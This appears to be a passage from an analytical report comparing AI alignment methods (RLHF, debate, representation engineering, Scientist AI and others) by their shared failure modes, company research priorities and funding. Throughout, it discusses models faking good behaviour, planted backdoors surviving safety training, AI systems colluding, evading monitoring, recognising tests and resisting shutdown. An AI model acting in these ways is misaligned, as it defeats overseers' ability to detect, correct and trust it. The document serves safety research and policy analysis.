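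The outcome depends largely on what researchers do with the time they save. Wen and colleagues say there are far more promising directions than people to work on them, so leaving well-specified problems to agents could free people to work on the rest. The experiments didn't measure whether this happened. Researchers could also build tests for problems that don't have any, as long as they check those tests carefully, because agents can optimise a bad score just as quickly.

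## Whether the widely used methods fail in the same ways

Automated agents can produce many variations on the methods that developers already use. A developer can also apply several methods to one model, hoping that each will catch what the others miss, but this works only if the methods don't all fail under the same conditions.

### How much protection extra methods add

Engineers call the use of several layers of protection defence in depth. A nuclear power plant has reliable equipment, surveillance to notice when something goes wrong, and emergency plans in case the first two aren't enough. Dung and Mai argue that AI developers need something similar, because no single alignment method is reliable enough to rule out a catastrophe.

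Suppose a developer can use either one method that fails one time in a hundred or ten methods that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail together only once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same conditions, they fail together one time in ten, which is no better than using one of the ten and worse than using the single method.

Real methods are probably somewhere in between, but even a partial overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose half of each method's failures have the same cause, such as a model that has learned to fake good behaviour. That cause arises 5% of the time and defeats all ten methods, so the risk can't fall below 5%, which is 500 million times the risk with independent methods. Adding an eleventh method that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the risk to 2.5%, while adding a much more reliable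 method with the same weakness as the first ten would leave it at 5%. Dung and Mai therefore think that researchers should often prefer a method that fails differently to one that fails less often.

Some experimental evidence suggests that popular methods share weaknesses. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model, making it misbehave only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. RLHF, fine-tuning on good answers, and training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour could all fail to remove the backdoor, even in combination. Because the researchers planted the backdoor deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a problem like this.

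### Seven methods and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai compare RLHF, AI feedback, debate, iterated amplification, weak-to-strong training (in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model), representation engineering and Scientist AI. Representation engineers can strengthen or weaken patterns of activity inside a model, or train the model to disrupt its own activity when it begins to do something harmful. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own that explains observations and answers questions, stating how uncertain it is.

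A failure mode is a condition under which a method may well fail to provide safety. The table lists the seven failure modes that Dung and Mai consider and the methods they think would withstand each.

| Failure mode | Methods that should withstand it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay for a safer method | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Debate |
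| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Representation engineering, amplification | Scientist AI |
| Models start faking good behaviour early in training | Debate, Scientist AI, amplification | |
| AI systems collude with one another | RLHF, representation engineering, amplification | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave widely | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, amplification | |
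| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, amplification | |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | Scientist AI | |

RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are all easy to add to the usual training process, but they share five of the seven failure modes. A developer who used all three would be little better protected than one who used only RLHF.

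All three methods are vulnerable to rapid progress in AI, but for somewhat different reasons. With RLHF, people eventually can't tell whether the model's work is good. As far as Dung and Mai knew, AI feedback had not worked with an evaluator much weaker than the model it was judging. Weak-to-strong training relies on each generation of AI to supervise the next, so a sudden jump could leave the supervisor too far behind.

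Scientist AI has only one clear failure mode in the table, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Amplification has two, but it requires a person to break up every task. Dung and Mai consider Scientist AI more tractable than amplification because it doesn't depend on human labels and has no obvious limit on its performance.

They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering. According to the table, each failure mode except dangerous generalisation should leave at least one of the two working. The combination would work only if the methods are compatible and developers have the resources to run debate. Without debate, a model that learns early to fake good behaviour could still defeat representation engineering.

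### Problems with the ratings

These ratings are Dung and Mai's judgements, not measurements. A mark against a method means its chance of failure isn't negligible, so a 2% chance and a 90% chance would get the same mark. Counting the marks also treats every failure mode as equally likely and equally serious.

The paper's text and table disagree in places. The table marks amplification as able to withstand both early deception and collusion, but according to the text, AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. If the text is right, amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and RLHF has only one more. The table also leaves open whether Scientist AI can withstand extreme growth in capabilities, while the text counts this as a failure mode, partly because a superintelligent chatbot without goals might still manipulate people, or someone might misuse it.

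Representation engineering doesn't fit the idea that easy-to-use methods fail in the same ways, because it is easy to use but has only two failure modes. A method with few failure modes can still work poorly in ordinary conditions. In Wu and colleagues' steering tests, difference in means, a representation engineering method, did far worse than a simple prompt.

The rating for debate is also questionable. Dung and Mai rate it as likely to fail if judging work isn't much easier than doing it, but debate is meant to make judging easier. Mixed experimental results show that whether it does depends on the kind of problem and the judge, and a single rating leaves out that variation.

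The analysis does support the narrower conclusion that combining RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training gives less protection than the number of methods suggests. All three teach a model from somebody's judgements of what it should do, so their shared weaknesses aren't surprising. But we can't conclude from three closely related methods that easy methods in general fail together. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and safety tests, which might catch some of the failures that training methods share.

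### How cost limits a safer method

A safer method's safety tax is the extra cost or lost performance that comes with using it. Even an effective method provides no protection if nobody is willing to use it. Dung and Mai give the extreme example of a plan to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010. Such systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but many developers would ignore the plan because more capable systems are so beneficial.

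Suppose an alignment method that is easy to use fails on 10% of AI systems and a harder one fails on 1%. If 30% of developers use the harder method, the rest use the easier one, and each developer builds the same number of systems, 7.3% of systems fail. Halving the harder method's failure rate would reduce this only to 7.15%. Making that method easy enough that 90% of developers use it would reduce it to 1.9%. Research that makes a safe method easier to use can therefore prevent more failures than research that makes it even safer.

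This is a good argument for ease of use, but not for working only on methods that are already easy to use. For example, it is uncertain how hard debate would be to use, partly because nobody has integrated it into a leading model. Dung and Mai suggest that a small amount of debate training might be enough, but researchers would have to work on debate to find out.

Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. If models began to resist shutdown, it would help to have already developed a training method that makes this less likely. American nuclear companies had no alternative reactor ready when the cost of light-water plants rose, and developing one took decades.

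### Limited capabilities as a safeguard

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The conclusion could still hold if one of these reasons turned out to be wrong.

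In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

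Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already given limited capabilities as one reason not to expect significant sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.

If the October review is right, the good safety record of current models is little evidence of whether their alignment methods would work on much more capable ones. Limited capabilities also provide less protection with each generation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was a separate assessment with much more access to Anthropic's data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's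 early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

A more capable model could weaken several of Anthropic's reasons at once, because it might be able to do more harm, hide its misalignment during tests and evade monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It cites its experience with earlier models as evidence against hidden misalignment, but this evidence is weaker if a new model is much better at hiding it.

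Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to a blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that helps protect against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic also raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low".

### What AI companies choose to study

Companies could depend less on similar methods by studying a wider range. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also considered what a company would gain from each kind of research.

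| Research area | Papers | What a company might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | More helpful chatbots that cause less offence |
| Interpretability | 19 | Technical recruits, and ideas for better models |
| Robustness (coping with unusual inputs) | 10 | Fewer embarrassing failures, and use in high-stakes work |
| Safety tests | 9 | Evidence for regulators and customers |
| Safety by design, including agent foundations | 2 | Little in the near term |
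| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Systems that cooperate well, though blame for failures is hard to assign |

The other nine papers covered four more areas, including honesty and the tendency to seek power. These totals don't show how much work went into easy methods, because the human feedback category includes both RLHF and debate. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour RLHF within that category, since its benefits are "quicker and more likely". They base this prediction on the companies' incentives, not on their count of papers.

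Incentives don't explain everything. Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of the interpretability papers, which may reflect its history and values more than any commercial advantage. The count also leaves out unpublished work. Companies are more likely to keep robustness research private, for example, because it could help people attack their models.

These priorities can also change fairly quickly. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control, which is meant to stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Two years later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* included a detailed appendix on monitoring how its models were used inside the company. Control may have been easier to adopt than safety by design because a company can apply it to the models it already has.

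Delaney and colleagues found little research on safety by design, interacting AI systems or simple models built to show dangerous behaviour, and saw no reason for companies to become much more interested. They conclude that these areas may progress slowly without outside money. They also recommend that funders consider what companies are likely to do anyway, and fund different work. This resembles Kitcher's case for dividing effort, but it also aims to find methods that fail for different reasons.

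### Funding for harder methods

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to build systems with a mathematical proof that their risk is below a chosen level. According to Delaney and colleagues, researchers would define precisely what counts as safe, prove that a system meets the definition, and train a system that is still highly capable.

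Proving a system safe would be very different from testing a finished neural network and finding nothing wrong. But Dung and Mai point out that even a system proven safe could cause a catastrophe if the definition of safety was too narrow. The system might also perform so badly that nobody used it.

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, is developing a single method, Scientist AI. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project with £15 million for research grants across many methods, in subjects ranging from computational complexity to cognitive science.

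These three initial commitments total roughly $130 million. That can fund a lot of theory and small experiments, but not a rival to the leading commercial models. A critic's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) puts Anthropic's deals for computing power alone at $500 billion. Most of that isn't for safety research, so the comparison doesn't show how much companies spend on alignment. It does suggest that grants of this size can help reduce a method's safety tax, but can't pay that tax for the whole industry.

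Companies might avoid much of that tax if they used Scientist AI only to check what their existing models do. They could then keep their more capable models and add a safeguard with different weaknesses. However, Dung and Mai are unsure whether the two systems might collude, and the safeguard would have to recognise dangerous actions by a model that may be more capable than it is.
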